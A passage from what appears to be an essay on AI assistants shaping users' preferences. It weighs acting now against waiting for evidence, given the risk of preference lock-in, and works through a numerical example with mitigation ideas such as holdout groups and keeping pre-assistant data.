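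Lock-in also makes delay risky in a way that most product faults don't, because once an assistant has changed what people want, they may endorse the result in their feedback, and the developer could lose the evidence that something had gone wrong. Kanwal and Tran add that societies already shape preferences on purpose, for instance by teaching children tolerance or discouraging smoking. Influence isn't always an intrusion, and it happens even when people refuse to think about it.

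The case for waiting is that acting on a fragile model can cause the harm it was meant to prevent. A shared assistant meant to reduce division could widen it, and making an assistant follow past preferences less closely could help a harmful norm spread. Such mistakes could reach all of an assistant's users at once. Users also have less say over a company's assistant than people have over how public schools and health agencies shape preferences, because those institutions answer to governments.

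The two-rule example can show what the dispute turns on. Suppose averaging and repulsion are equally likely, and users have personal assistants while the developer waits for an experiment that will settle the matter. Acting now means choosing the shared assistant, with an expected gap of 0.53. Waiting leads to an expected gap of 0.33 if the developer can still act afterwards. But if there is a probability $r$ that the gap gets stuck at 0.6 in the meantime, the expected gap is

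$$0.33\,(1-r) + 0.6\,r$$

Waiting is then better if $r$ is below about 74%. If lock-in would instead leave the camps at opposite extremes, with a gap of 1.0, waiting is better only if $r$ is below about 30%. People who agree about the updating rule can therefore disagree about whether to wait, because they differ on how soon lock-in could happen and how bad it would be.

Nobody has measured how soon lock-in could happen. Most measured persuasion effects fade, which is some reason to think developers have time to run experiments, but years of daily use could still have a lasting effect.

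Developers can also make waiting safer. They could keep data from before people used their assistants, and leave a small group of volunteers on an older design or without an assistant. Comparing the volunteers with other users would help developers notice changes that don't show up in ordinary feedback, and they could retrain on the old data if they found that users' feedback had become unreliable. Developers can take both steps without knowing which updating rule is right, and both would be hard to take once AI had influenced nearly everyone's views.
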